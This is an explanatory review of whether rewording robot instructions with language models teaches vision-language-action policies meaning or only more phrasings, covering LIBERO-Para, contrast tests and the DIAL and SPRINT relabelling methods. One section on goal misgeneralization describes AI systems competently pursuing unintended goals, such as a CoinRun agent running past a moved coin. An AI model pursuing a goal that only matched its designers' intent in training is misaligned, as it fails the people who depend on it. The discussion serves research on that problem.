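# Training robot policies on instructions rewritten by language models: does it teach meaning or only more wordings?

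## Why do robot policies respond to wording instead of meaning?

A language-conditioned policy is a program that chooses a robot's actions based on a written instruction, such as "turn on the stove", and what the robot observes, usually camera images and joint positions. Most such policies learn from demonstrations. A person steers the robot arm through a task by remote control while a computer records the images and the arm's movements. Each recording is labeled with a sentence naming the task, called the task's canonical instruction. A paraphrase is another wording that asks for the same outcome, such as "switch on the hob".

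Trained policies often treat a reworded instruction as a different order, even when a person would see the two as the same. Policies that almost never fail under the canonical instruction can fail on a quarter to a half of their attempts when someone rewords it. Much of the reason is how engineers train them.

### Training by imitation

The usual method is behaviour cloning, which means adjusting a policy until it reproduces the actions in the recorded demonstrations. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *LIBERO*, a widely used collection of simulated tasks for a robot arm, state the objective for many tasks at once. With each task represented by its instruction, it reads:

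$$\min_{\pi}\ \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ \mathbb{E}_{(o,a)\sim D_k}\left[\sum_{t}\mathcal{L}\big(\pi(o_{\le t},\,\ell_k),\ a_t\big)\right]$$

Here π is the policy, K is the number of tasks, D<sub>k</sub> is the set of demonstrations for task k, and ℓ<sub>k</sub> is that task's canonical instruction. The robot's observations up to moment t are o<sub>≤t</sub>, and a<sub>t</sub> is the action the human operator took at that moment. The loss 𝓛 grows as the policy's action departs from the operator's, and training searches for the policy with the smallest average loss. The instruction is one more input that may help to predict the next action, and the formula does not measure whether the policy has understood it.

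Many recent policies are vision-language-action models, or VLAs. Developers build a VLA by taking a vision-language model, a neural network already trained on large amounts of images and text, and training it further to output robot actions. Some add tokens for movements to the model's vocabulary, so that it generates actions the way it generates words. Others attach an action expert, a separate module that turns the model's internal states into motor commands. Developers start from a vision-language model partly because it has presumably learned from ordinary text that "hob" and "stove" mean much the same thing, but behaviour cloning doesn't specifically train the policy to use that knowledge.

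### An instruction can work as a task number

LIBERO-Goal is a suite of ten LIBERO tasks that use the same objects in the same places and differ only in the goal, such as putting the bowl on the plate, putting the bowl on the stove, or pushing the plate to the front of the stove. The opening image doesn't show which task to do, so the policy has to use the instruction. But it can treat each instruction as a label for one of the ten tasks, without understanding what the words mean.

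A policy could fit the demonstrations just as well if the ten sentences were replaced with the numbers 1 to 10, because each behaviour would still have its own input. More generally, let h be any function that gives a different value for each of the ten strings. A policy that computes h(ℓ) and then produces the movement belonging to that value can reach the same training loss as a policy that works out what the instruction means, even if that loss is zero. The training loss evaluates π only at ℓ<sub>1</sub> to ℓ<sub>10</sub>, so it does not constrain the response to any other string, such as "switch on the hob".

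The function h can also be very crude. In LIBERO-Goal, the words "turn", "push", "middle", "rack", "cheese" and "inside" each occur in exactly one instruction, so a policy can identify six of the ten tasks from one word each.

Liu and colleagues came across a sign of this in 2023. They gave some policies embeddings of the task descriptions, lists of numbers that a pretrained language model computes from a text, and gave others embeddings of bare task numbers. The policies given descriptions did no better. These policies were not VLAs, and they learned tasks one after another, so the result shows that a task number was enough on that benchmark but doesn't show how a VLA uses its instructions.

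Training data outside LIBERO can be nearly as repetitive. *Limited Linguistic Diversity in Embodied AI Datasets* (Wanna, Luhtaru and colleagues, 2026) counts the instructions in several popular training sets. RT-1, a large collection of kitchen demonstrations on real robots, has 577 distinct instructions built from 49 words. LIBERO has 112 distinct instructions, and BRIDGE, another real-robot collection, has 11,693. Most of the repetition comes from pairing one command with many recorded trials. The combinations of words are also limited. RT-1's instructions frequently ask the robot to pick a banana but never to move one, so the noun alone is a strong clue to the action. The study examined only text and did not compare policies trained on more and less varied language, so it shows that the data give policies an opportunity to take shortcuts but does not prove that they do.

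### Goal misgeneralization

Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, call the general pattern goal misgeneralization. It occurs when a trained system competently pursues, in new situations, a goal that matched the intended one only in training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated it with agents that learn video games from rewards. In the game CoinRun, the agent crosses a level full of enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end in training, so going right earned the same reward as getting the coin. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, generally ignoring the coin.

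The training levels in that experiment were already highly varied, since the game generates them automatically, but that variety did not help. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the levels helped a great deal, because in those levels achieving one goal no longer meant achieving the other.

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) widened the definition to any learning system, including those that learn from examples, as behaviour-cloned policies do. They argue that two settings of a network's parameters can fit the training data equally well but behave differently on new data, and that which one training produces depends on the network's built-in biases and chance. The definition requires only behaviour that an observer can describe as doing some task well, not an inner representation of a goal. In one case, they prompted Gopher, a large language model, with ten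 examples in which it had to ask a user for two unknown values before working out an expression. Given "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, the model asked "What's 6?" before answering.

A robot policy is meant to do what an instruction asks, but it can instead learn to perform the movement that goes with a particular string of words. Both goals produce the same behaviour on the training data, so that data can't show which one the policy has learned. The second is a surface-keyed goal, which the policy selects by the form of the words rather than by what they ask for. A meaning-tracking policy behaves the same when only the wording changes and differently when the request changes, even for wordings that were not in its training data.

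People can disagree about whether a robot that fails on a paraphrase has the wrong goal or lacks a skill. A robot that goes astray at the word "hob" may be competently pursuing something else, or it may never have learned to connect "hob" with the stove. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) would classify incompetent behaviour, as in the second case, as capability misgeneralization. Langosco and colleagues concede that the two kinds of failure are hard to separate in supervised learning, which includes behaviour cloning. Shah and colleagues speak of a wrong goal only where the system is capable of the intended task in the new setting.

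### How much success depends on the exact words

*LIBERO-Para* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the most careful measurement of the problem before any remedy. It changes only the instructions for the ten LIBERO-Goal tasks and keeps the simulated scene the same. Because the ten tasks share one starting scene, a policy cannot score well by ignoring the words, as it can in scenes that allow only one task.

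The benchmark's paraphrases change the wording for the object, the action or both. For the object, "stove" becomes "gas stove", "cooktop" or "cooker". Changes to the action include a different verb ("switch on the stove"), a rebuilt sentence ("go to the stove and turn it on") and an indirect request ("could you turn on the stove?" or simply "the stove is still off"). Three kinds of object change, ten kinds of action change and their thirty combinations make 43 types. Most types have roughly 100 paraphrases, for a total of 4,092.

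Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, wrote the paraphrases and filtered them in further calls. Fifteen people then judged whether the instructions in each of 205 randomly sampled pairs called for the same behaviour in the scene. A majority accepted 204 pairs, and at least 12 of the 15 accepted 183. The doubtful cases were mostly indirect forms. Those doubts seem fair, because a robot that does nothing when told "the stove is still off" has not obviously made a mistake. Failures on hints therefore deserve less weight than failures on direct instructions such as "turn on the range".

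Kim and colleagues tested seven VLA configurations, from 0.6 to 7.5 billion parameters, each with five random seeds per paraphrase. All seven had trained on LIBERO's canonical instructions but not on the paraphrases. The table gives success rates in per cent. Its last column gives the share of failures in which the robot's hand strayed far from the path of successful attempts.

| Policy | Canonical instruction | All paraphrases | Drop (points) | Paraphrases that keep the object's name | Paraphrases that rename the object | Failures far from the right path |
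|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 98.8 | 76.0 | 22.8 | 89.4 | 63.8 | 92.5 |
| π0.5 | 97.6 | 71.4 | 26.2 | 88.5 | 56.0 | 91.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, four LIBERO suites | 96.1 | 63.7 | 32.4 | 90.4 | 39.4 | 90.9 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, LIBERO-Goal only | 97.9 | 64.7 | 33.2 | 90.0 | 41.7 | 95.5 |
| X-VLA | 97.8 | 62.1 | 35.7 | 80.2 | 46.1 | 86.3 |
| π0.5, vision-language model frozen | 78.6 | 39.1 | 39.5 | 50.0 | 30.2 | 79.5 |
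| VLA-Adapter | 98.2 | 46.3 | 51.9 | 66.2 | 29.1 | 92.2 |

Every configuration loses between 22.8 and 51.9 points when the instructions are reworded. Scores on the original wording barely predict this loss, as VLA-Adapter has the second-best such score and loses more than half of it. Having more parameters does not prevent the loss either, since OpenVLA-OFT, with 7.5 billion, ends up within three points of X-VLA, with 0.9 billion.

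#### Renamed objects

Most of the drop in success comes from renaming the object. Success is 19.8 to 51.0 points lower on paraphrases that rename the object than on those that keep its name. For the OpenVLA-OFT model trained on LIBERO-Goal alone, rewording everything except the object's name lowers success by about 8 points, and renaming the object lowers it by another 48. Renaming has the larger effect in six of the seven configurations, though the gap is small for VLA-Adapter (32 points from other rewording, then 37 from renaming). For the frozen version of π0.5, the other changes lower success more.

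Kim and colleagues attribute the pattern to the small number of basic movements a tabletop robot can make. A given object usually allows only one or two of them, so the noun carries most of the information about the task. LIBERO-Goal's instructions also use only one name for each object, so training on them gives a policy that has linked "stove" to certain movements no reason to link "range" to the same ones. A policy that responds to wording instead of meaning would produce this result, but so would one that doesn't know the word "range".

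Indirect requests also lower the success rate. Averaged over the seven configurations, it falls from 82.7% with the original action wording to about 48% for questions and hints. The worst combination, a hint that uses a common synonym for the object, succeeds 30.4% of the time.

#### Failures that leave the right path

To study how the robots failed, Kim and colleagues averaged the paths of the robot's hand in successful attempts at each task. They then measured how far each failed path lay from that average, using a method that tolerates differences in speed. They counted a failure as divergent if its path lay farther from the average than that of any successful attempt. By this measure, 79.5 to 95.5% of failures were divergent, and few were near misses in which the hand followed the correct route but fumbled. Stricter thresholds raised the divergent share.

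The paper concludes that paraphrases disrupt task identification and leave motor control largely intact. The measure does not fully support this, because a hand lands far from the average path whether it heads straight for the wrong object, drifts or stalls. The result is what one would expect from goal misgeneralization, but that term requires the policy to competently carry out some other task, which the result does not show.

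#### More tasks, and a frozen language model

LIBERO-Para tests two versions of OpenVLA-OFT, one trained only on LIBERO-Goal and one trained on four LIBERO suites, with four times as many tasks. The extra tasks made almost no difference. The first version loses 33.2 points and the second 32.4. When objects are renamed, the version trained on more tasks does slightly worse, losing 51.0 points against 48.3. Each extra task comes with its own fixed sentence, so the policy can keep matching sentences to tasks without learning what they mean. In the same way, adding CoinRun levels with the coin still at the right-hand end gives an agent no reason to learn to seek the coin.

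The other comparison uses π0.5, which pairs a vision-language model with an action expert. If training on robot data damages the vision-language model's knowledge of words, then freezing that model and training only the action expert should preserve that knowledge. Kim and colleagues tried this, and the frozen version did worse on everything. Its success rate was 78.6% on the canonical instructions and 39.1% on the paraphrases, against 97.6% and 71.4% when both parts were trained. It also had many more near misses (12.5% of all attempts, against 2.4%). Kim and colleagues suggest that the frozen model may sometimes have identified the task while the action expert could not execute it precisely.

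The experiment is hard to interpret, because a policy this weak on the original wording has problems beyond language. But it suggests that intact word knowledge in one part of the network is not enough. The action expert still has to learn which internal states go with which movements, and it learns that from the same few canonical sentences.

#### Other measurements

Kim and colleagues tested only in simulation, on one family of tasks. Two other tests had similar results, though both also used LIBERO. In an earlier version of the dataset audit, *Let's Talk About Language!*, Wanna, Luhtaru and colleagues had GPT-4o reword the instructions for ten longer LIBERO tasks, then tested OpenVLA, an older VLA, on the new wording. Average success fell from 66% to 32%. They aimed the rewording at verbs, objects and sentence patterns rare in the training data, so this is probably a harder test than everyday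 speech.

Wang, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *IndustrialVLA-Bench*, ran LIBERO-Para on six publicly released policies, including π0.5 and Xiaomi-Robotics-0. The six policies' average scores span 1.58 points on the standard LIBERO tasks and 31.08 points on the paraphrases. Wang and colleagues consider only three of their six reproductions faithful enough for strict comparison, and among those three the spans are 1.36 and 23.10 points. Standard LIBERO, the benchmark researchers quote most often, therefore barely distinguishes policies that differ greatly in how well they handle rewording.

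On the project page for *LIBERO-Para*, Kim and colleagues suggest that training on more varied instructions may be essential. They did not test this because a language model had written their benchmark, and they worried that training paraphrases from a language model would overlap with it.

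## What would show that a policy follows meaning and not a longer list of phrasings?

Suppose engineers run the experiment that Kim and colleagues did not run, training a policy on several wordings of every instruction, and the policy then succeeds on new wordings. The success rate alone doesn't show whether the policy has learned what the instructions mean or only a longer list of sentences.

### Seventy strings and two policies

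In a hypothetical example, a robot faces one scene with ten tasks, as in LIBERO-Goal, and engineers write seven phrasings for each task, so the training data contain 70 distinct instructions. For one task the phrasings are "put the bowl on the plate", the same sentence with "place" or "set" instead of "put", "please put the bowl on the plate", "set the bowl down on the plate", "move the bowl onto the plate" and "pick up the bowl and put it on the plate". Another task has the same seven sentences with "stove" instead of "plate".

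Policy A stores the 70 strings, each with its movement. Given a new instruction, it finds the stored string it can reach by adding, deleting or replacing the fewest words, and performs that string's movement. Policy B works out which objects the instruction refers to and what should happen to them. Both reproduce the demonstrations perfectly, so their training loss is identical.

| Test instruction | What is new about it | Policy A | Policy B |
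|---|---|---|---|
| "please set the bowl on the plate" | A new sentence made of familiar words | Puts the bowl on the plate, because the nearest strings belong to that task | Puts the bowl on the plate |
| "put the bowl on the hob" | A new word for the stove | Guesses, because the "stove" and "plate" sentences are each one word away | Puts the bowl on the stove, if it knows the word "hob" |
| "put the bowl beside the plate" | One changed word, and a different request | Puts the bowl on the plate | Sets the bowl down next to the plate, if it has the skill |
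| "put the bowl on the stove", in a trial that counts as a success only if the bowl ends up on the plate | Another task's instruction | Puts the bowl on the stove | Puts the bowl on the stove |

Only the words "hob" and "beside" distinguish the two policies. Both will succeed on a test that uses new sentences made of familiar words. The more strings policy A stores, the better it will look on this test, because a new sentence is then more likely to be close to a stored one.

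Neural networks don't store whole sentences and compare them word by word, but one real policy behaves a little like Policy A. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much each of 210 paraphrases lowered the success of OpenVLA, which was trained on ten fixed instructions per suite. The loss was smaller for paraphrases that resembled the training instruction on the surface (a correlation of 0.36) or in their embeddings (0.47). Human judgments of whether the paraphrase kept the meaning did not correlate with the loss (0.00). Part of the pattern comes from differences between kinds of rewording. The relation between similarity and loss was weak for OpenVLA-OFT and absent for π0.5, so it does not hold for robot policies in general.

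### What a rewritten label can teach

Instruction augmentation means adding further instruction labels to existing demonstrations without recording new actions. Take a demonstration with observation o, instruction ℓ and action a. Augmentation adds a copy with a new instruction ℓ′ and the same action, so the training loss now contains

$$\mathcal{L}\big(\pi(o,\ell),\,a\big)+\mathcal{L}\big(\pi(o,\ell'),\,a\big)$$

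Both terms are smallest when the policy gives the action a for both ℓ and ℓ′, so the added term pushes the policy to treat the two sentences alike. A rewritten label therefore teaches the policy which differences between sentences don't matter, but neither term penalizes it for also giving a in response to "put the bowl beside the plate".

A policy learns which differences in wording matter from demonstrations that pair the same scene with different actions. In the illustration, the original ten strings contain 45 pairs of different requests (10 × 9 / 2). Expanding to 70 strings adds 21 pairs of equivalent sentences for each task and raises the number of pairs with different meanings to 2,205, but these pairs still express the same 45 distinctions, none of which is between "on" and "beside".

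If each task has its own scene, a policy can fit every demonstration using only the camera image, however many phrasings the engineers add. To penalize a policy that ignores the words, they need a contrasting instruction, which asks for a different action in the same scene. They also need a recording of that action, which a rewriting model can't supply.

This reasoning covers only what the training loss enforces. A policy might still respond correctly to "beside" because of what its vision-language model learned from ordinary text. The augmented data neither requires this nor rules it out.

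### Three tests

Researchers who study language software faced the same problem before roboticists did. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method that tests a program using only its inputs and outputs. Its invariance tests change the input in ways that should not affect the output, such as swapping one city for another in a tweet whose mood the program has to judge. Its directional expectation tests change the input in ways that should shift the output in a known way. For example, if two questions ask for the population of England and "England" is replaced with "Turkey" in one of them, the program should stop calling them duplicates.

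A result from Ribeiro and colleagues shows why both kinds of test are necessary. They trained BERT, a language model, to spot duplicate questions, and it reached 91.1% accuracy on the standard test. On simple constructed pairs, it failed 22.8% of the time when the questions differed only by a synonym, such as "more vocal" and "more outspoken", marking questions with the same meaning as different. It failed 98% of the time when they differed by "before" and "after", as in whether it is unhealthy to eat before or after 10pm, marking questions with different meanings as duplicates.

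#### Invariance under rewording

An invariance test compares a robot's success under the canonical instruction with its success under a paraphrase, from the same starting positions. Policies A and B both pass if the paraphrase uses familiar words. A policy that ignores the instruction also passes if the scene has only one plausible task.

A paraphrase must ask for the same task as the original instruction, which is hard to ensure. Li and colleagues had one language model write paraphrases and another judge them. One of the researchers then read 240 that had passed and rejected 78 because they changed the task. When the team counted only the accepted paraphrases, the measured losses stayed within their original margins of error. However, the share rejected, about a third, was far higher than the share of doubtful items found in the human check of LIBERO-Para.

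#### Sensitivity to a changed request

A policy that follows meaning must also change its behaviour when the request changes. Very small edits can test this. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, recommended that dataset builders edit some test items by hand, just enough to change the correct answer. In one dataset, a model decides whether a sentence is true of two photographs, and one edit changes the number of chow dogs in the sentence from two to three. They did this for ten datasets, and model scores were up to 25% lower on the edited items.

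They also proposed a stricter score, contrast consistency, under which a model gets credit only if it answers every item in a group of near-identical items correctly. A robot version would pair "put the bowl on the plate" with "put the bowl beside the plate" and count a success only if the robot does both. Policy A would score zero on such pairs.

Gardner and colleagues observed that automatic paraphrasing can produce some of the needed variety, but edits that change the answer are much harder to automate, because writing them usually takes a model that can already do the task. Such edits would be easier to write with today's language models, but a robot must also be physically able to carry out the changed request. If a policy has never placed one object beside another, testing it on "beside" may measure its dexterity rather than its understanding of the word.

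The wrong-instruction probe is a cruder check on sensitivity that needs no new skills. As Li and colleagues define it, the researcher gives the policy another task's training instruction but leaves the scene, the starting state and the success check as they were for the original task. If the robot still completes the original task, it didn't need the instruction. The language share expresses the result as a fraction:

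$$\text{language share}=\frac{S_{\text{correct}}-S_{\text{wrong}}}{S_{\text{correct}}}$$

Here S is the success rate with the correct or the wrong instruction. A policy that succeeds 90% of the time with the correct instruction and 60% with the wrong one has a language share of (90 − 60)/90, or one third. This share is an upper limit on how much the policy depends on the words, since a wrong instruction can also draw the robot away from a task it would otherwise have done.

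Some researchers leave the instruction blank instead of substituting a wrong one. But a blank is unlike anything in training, so the policy may fail only because the input is unfamiliar. A wrong instruction avoids this problem because it is a fluent sentence that the policy knows. Li and colleagues found language shares from 2% to 100% for a single policy, depending on the suite, so the wrong-instruction test is worth running. However, it detects only policies that don't use the words. It can't separate a policy that follows meaning from one that has learned a longer list of phrasings, because both follow the substituted instruction.

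#### Extension beyond the training language

A held-out phrasing is a paraphrase that engineers keep out of training and use only for testing. Policy A handles one such phrasing, "Please set the bowl on the plate", so success on held-out phrasings is weak evidence that a policy follows meaning unless they also differ from the training instructions in vocabulary, sentence type or writer. Both the invariance and sensitivity tests need repeating with phrasings that differ in these ways.

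The most direct test uses words that were not in the training instructions. If a policy fails on "hob", researchers can check whether the cause is not knowing the word by asking the original vision-language model to point out the hob in the picture. New sentence types also matter, because a policy may have learned a hundred commands but no questions or hints. Instructions from a different source matter too, because one language model may repeat the same habits across a thousand rewordings. Li and colleagues took all their phrasings, including the held-out ones, from one company's models, and they name human-written instructions as the stronger test.

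### Could variety itself teach meaning?

The case for augmentation is stronger than the example of policy A suggests. A fails because it measures the distance between instructions by counting words. If its measure placed "hob" near "stove" and "beside" far from "on", its nearest match would usually be right, and it would be hard to say what B has that A lacks. A vision-language model already has a measure like this from its training on text, and a moderate number of rewordings might be enough to make the robot's actions depend on it. Memorizing strings also gets harder for a network as their number grows, so a general rule may become easier to learn.

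The precedent comes from instruction tuning, which means training a language model further on many text tasks, each phrased as an instruction. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) did this with a model of 137 billion parameters and more than 60 datasets, writing ten instruction templates for each dataset. They tested the model on whole categories of task that they had left out of training. It beat GPT-3, which had no instruction tuning, on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model saw worked examples.

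The comparison with task names helps show whether an instruction works only as a label. One version of the model trained with the dataset's name in front of each input instead of a sentence. It averaged 46.6 on four kinds of unseen task when tested with ordinary instructions. The model trained on such instructions averaged 55.2, so the sentences taught it something that the labels did not.

In *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) trained models for the same number of steps with one prompt wording per dataset, an average of 5.7, or an average of 8.03, then tested them on new tasks with new prompts. Going from one to 5.7 raised the median score on 8 of 11 datasets and narrowed the spread of scores between prompts on 7. Going from 5.7 to 8.03 raised the median on 9 and narrowed the spread on 8. This is the best evidence that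 more wordings can make a model less dependent on any one of them.

Wei and colleagues got a different result from a similar comparison. Their scores barely changed whether they used one, four or ten templates per dataset, but performance rose by almost 10% when they used up to four datasets for each kind of task instead of one. Sanh and colleagues suspect that their own prompts, written by 36 contributors who were encouraged to be creative, were more diverse. They also found that adding datasets raised scores without consistently narrowing the spread across prompts. Task variety and wording variety may have different effects, and a robot policy trained on ten tasks gets very little task variety.

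Neither result proves that the models understood their instructions, and Sanh and colleagues explicitly take no position on why prompts help. In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick (2021) trained models on a logical inference task with templates that were useful, irrelevant or misleading. Irrelevant and moderately misleading templates, such as one asking whether one sentence paraphrases the other, worked as well as useful ones. Only templates that described an unrelated task did clearly worse. *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models* (2023) reports a test of three families of instruction-tuned models, including the successors of both projects, on instructions that 36 graduate students wrote for 75 tasks. All three families consistently did worse on phrasings they had not trained on.

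#### How sensitive language models still are

Larger and newer models have reduced this problem without removing it. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reworded six multiple-choice benchmarks and tested models including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, two commercial models released in 2025. The most damaging type of paraphrase lowered Opus 4.5's score by an average of 0.38 points and that of GPT-5, running with minimal reasoning, by 5.66. Typos, split words and similar damage lowered them by 6.49 and 9.32. Step-by-step reasoning only slightly reduced Opus 4.5's average loss under such damage, from 2.79 points to 2.38. The paraphrase results may understate the problem because GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases and, as Romanou and colleagues point out, machine rewording may standardize a question and make it easier. A robot benchmark that relies on machine-written paraphrases could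 understate it for the same reason.

*Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis (Sadrieh, 2026), comes closest to the question about augmentation. Sadrieh trained four language models on several phrasings of each prompt. Accuracy rose, but results on individual questions did not reliably become less dependent on the phrasing. On average, 54% of the variability on a question came from the interaction between that question and the wording, so a phrasing that helped on one question hurt on another. Sadrieh attributes part of this to training. For 57% of the parameters, at least two phrasings pushed in opposite directions, and averaging them cancelled about a fifth of the update. Resolving those conflicts nearly halved the variability in fully retrained models, with little loss of accuracy.

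A robot policy may succeed on 80% of trials with the canonical instruction and 80% with a paraphrase but fail on different trials each time. To detect this, researchers have to compare the results for each starting position, not just the averages.

### Evidence that would decide between the two views

If augmentation mostly gives the policy a longer list of phrasings, its success on new instructions should fall as their wording gets further from the training instructions, whatever they mean. It should also often perform the original action after a one-word edit changes the request. If augmentation teaches meaning, success should depend on whether the request is the same, and differences in wording should matter little.

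An experiment can also vary the number of phrasings, as Sanh and colleagues did. A longer list helps with sentences close to something on it. If going from seven phrasings to seventy also improves success on instructions with object names that appear in none of the seventy, it becomes hard to argue that the policy has only learned a longer list. The experiment needs a control policy that gets the same extra training steps without the rewritten instructions, because more training alone can improve a policy.

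A more telling experiment would test whether a word learned in one task works in another. Engineers could train with "hob" only in phrasings of "turn on the stove", then ask the robot to "put the bowl on the hob". Policy A would still have to guess between the stove and the plate, since the nearest strings haven't changed. A policy that succeeds where its matched control fails has applied the word to a movement that was never paired with it in training. That would be strong evidence for the optimistic view, and the experiment would need no new demonstrations.

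No set of tests can prove that a policy follows meaning. Gardner and colleagues point out that contrast sets can reveal a wrong rule but can't confirm the right one, since nobody can write down every sentence close to a given one. Failing on a single kind of edit is enough to reject the claim, as when a policy can put the bowl either on or beside the plate but keeps putting it on the plate when the instruction says "beside".

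## How do models relabel robot instructions, and what did the DIAL experiments find?

What a new instruction can teach a policy depends on what its writer could see. In instruction augmentation, a language model given only the original instruction can reword it, while a model also given images from before and after the robot moved can describe what happened. In an early comparison on a real robot, three ways of varying the language without images all did worse than no augmentation, while labels chosen using images helped a good deal. Most of the improvement was on instructions about where objects were, and very little was on instructions that only used different words.

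### Kinds of relabelling

Text-only rewriting takes the least work, since a list of synonyms is enough. Xiao, Chan and colleagues (2022) wrote such a list for a kitchen robot in *Robotic Skill Acquisition via Instruction Augmentation with Vision-Language Models*. It can replace "pick" with "lift", "brown" with "coffee colored", and "bowl" with "half dome" or "chalice". It can also replace "orange" with "a small orange" or "a large orange", regardless of the fruit's actual size. A language model writes more natural sentences, but if it is given only text, it has no information about the orange's size either.

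In visually grounded relabelling, the model gets images of the episode along with the instruction. In *Task Robustness via Re-Labelling Vision-Action Robot Data*, Kuramshin, Aslan and colleagues (2026) give Gemini 2.5 Pro an instruction and a picture of the scene and ask for other wordings. "Pick up the blue coffee mug" might become "retrieve the coffee mug next to the laptop", which adds the mug's location, a detail that can't be inferred from the original instruction.

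#### Joining and splitting episodes

Engineers can also change which stretch of a recording a label covers. *SPRINT* (Zhang, Pertsch and colleagues, 2023) starts from long recordings that people have already divided into labeled steps. A language model, LLaMA-13B, summarizes the labels of neighboring steps, so that "put a mug in the coffee machine" and "push the brew button" become "make coffee". The two steps then form one longer demonstration under the new label. Doing this for every run of consecutive steps produced 2.5 times as many instructions in ALFRED, a household simulator, and twice as many in recordings from a real robot arm. The model's only input is text, but "make coffee" covers more than either original label, so it is not a paraphrase.

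Zhang and colleagues also join steps from different recordings. One recording might show the robot cleaning a mug, and another might begin with a mug going into the coffee machine. Nobody recorded the movement between the two, so behaviour cloning has nothing to copy. They use offline reinforcement learning instead, in which a policy learns from fixed recordings to collect as much reward as possible. Call the steps A and B, their labels z<sub>A</sub> and z<sub>B</sub>, and the joined label ẑ. The reward is

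$$R(s,a,\hat z)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{at the last moment of B}\\ Q(s,a,z_B) & \text{at the last moment of A}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where s is the robot's situation, a is its action and Q is the current estimate of how likely the robot is to complete B from there. Finishing A therefore earns more when it leaves the robot well placed to start B. The joined label is just the two old ones with "and" between them, because summaries of randomly paired steps often came out confusing. Policies pre-trained this way learned new long tasks faster than policies from earlier pre-training methods. That is a result about skills, and it reveals little about wording.

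Splitting a task into sub-tasks is harder for a model that sees only text because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, it would need the robot's observations to find where to cut. Kuramshin and colleagues give Gemini those observations and have it work in three steps. Gemini first lists the sub-tasks from the instruction and the opening image. It then uses the video to mark when each sub-task starts and ends. Finally, it writes other wordings for each sub-task based on that sub-task's first image. This process split 82 simulated LIBERO tasks into 146 sub-tasks.

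One of their episodes, in which the robot puts a white mug on a plate and a chocolate pudding to the left of it, is split into eight pieces, starting with "grasp the white mug" and "lift the white mug". The new labels call the pudding "the small rectangular object", which gives the policy a word for its shape but drops its name. The labels can also be wrong. In a worked example in Kuramshin and colleagues' prompt, the task is to place a mug on the left plate, but the sub-tasks place it on the right plate. Policies trained on the new labels improved on some reworded instructions but not on others.

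Hoepner, Tiddi and van Hoof (2025), in *Data Augmentation for Instruction Following Policies via Trajectory Segmentation*, used a grid-world game and a simulated robot arm. They had a small set of labeled clips and a large set of long, unlabeled recordings in which an agent does one thing after another. When they cut the long recordings at random and labeled the pieces, the trained policy got worse. They then trained a model to recognize where one instruction ends and the next begins. When they used this model's cuts, the policy did as well as one trained on twice as much labeled data.

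#### Describing the same episode in more detail

A short goal such as "pick up the cup" doesn't specify which arm to use, where to grip or how to turn the cup. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) added such details in *FineVLA*. They took 972,247 recordings from ten public datasets, grouped those with similar movements and kept 47,159 representative ones. Qwen3.5-Plus, a vision-language model, used frames from each recording to break the action into ordered steps and describe the arm, the object, the point of contact, the path and the change in the scene. Human annotators then compared each description with the video and corrected it. The average instruction grew from 9.3 words to 96.8.

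The human check was worthwhile because vision-language models still miss many of these details. Hu and colleagues wrote 1,030 questions about robot videos, and the best of five general-purpose models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 62.1% correctly.

### How DIAL labels 80,000 episodes

Xiao and colleagues named their method DIAL, short for Data-driven Instruction Augmentation for Language-conditioned Control. In 2026, Kuramshin and colleagues still described it as the method most closely related to their own way of varying language. DIAL is worth examining closely because Xiao and colleagues tested visually grounded and text-only augmentation on the same robot with the same demonstrations.

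The robot has wheels and one arm, and it operates in an office kitchen. Human operators steered it through 80,000 successful demonstrations, each in response to one of 551 fixed commands. The commands are repetitive, with 342 of them asking the robot to move one object near another, as in "move pepsi can near rxbar blueberry".

Xiao and colleagues sent 2,800 of these episodes to crowd workers, who saw only the first and last camera images and wrote, in their own words, how someone should command a robot to get from the first to the last. Each episode got two descriptions, which made 5,600 pairs of episode and sentence. The other 96.5% of the episodes had only the operator's command.

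#### Training the labeler

The labeler is CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on images and text from the internet. CLIP turns a picture into a list of numbers, turns a sentence into another list of the same length, and places the two close together when they match. Xiao and colleagues trained it further on the 5,600 pairs. They passed the first and last images through CLIP and used a small extra network to merge the results into one vector v<sub>n</sub> for episode n. CLIP's text half turned the worker's sentence into a vector t<sub>n</sub>. Both vectors have length one, so their product t·v is larger the more closely they point the same way. For a batch of B pairs (64 in the experiments), training minimizes

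$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{n=1}^{B}\left[\log\frac{e^{\,t_n\cdot v_n/\alpha}}{\sum_{k=1}^{B}e^{\,t_k\cdot v_n/\alpha}}+\log\frac{e^{\,t_n\cdot v_n/\alpha}}{\sum_{k=1}^{B}e^{\,t_n\cdot v_k/\alpha}}\right]$$

The left fraction is the probability of picking the correct sentence out of the 64 for a given episode, and the right fraction is the probability of picking the correct episode for a given sentence. Both approach 1, and the loss approaches 0, when each sentence lies much closer to its own episode than to the others. The temperature α controls how strongly small differences in closeness affect these probabilities.

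CLIP needed both its internet training and the robot examples to label episodes well. It was much less accurate without training on the robot examples, and so was a copy that started from random weights and saw only the robot data.

#### Where the sentences come from

DIAL picks a description for each episode from a pool of 18,719 sentences. About half came from the crowd workers, and GPT-3 wrote the rest by rephrasing the 551 commands. Xiao and colleagues tuned GPT-3's prompt to make it invent details, so "pick up the orange" might become "retrieve the orange from the sink" even if the scene had no sink. They expected CLIP to reject sentences that didn't match the images.

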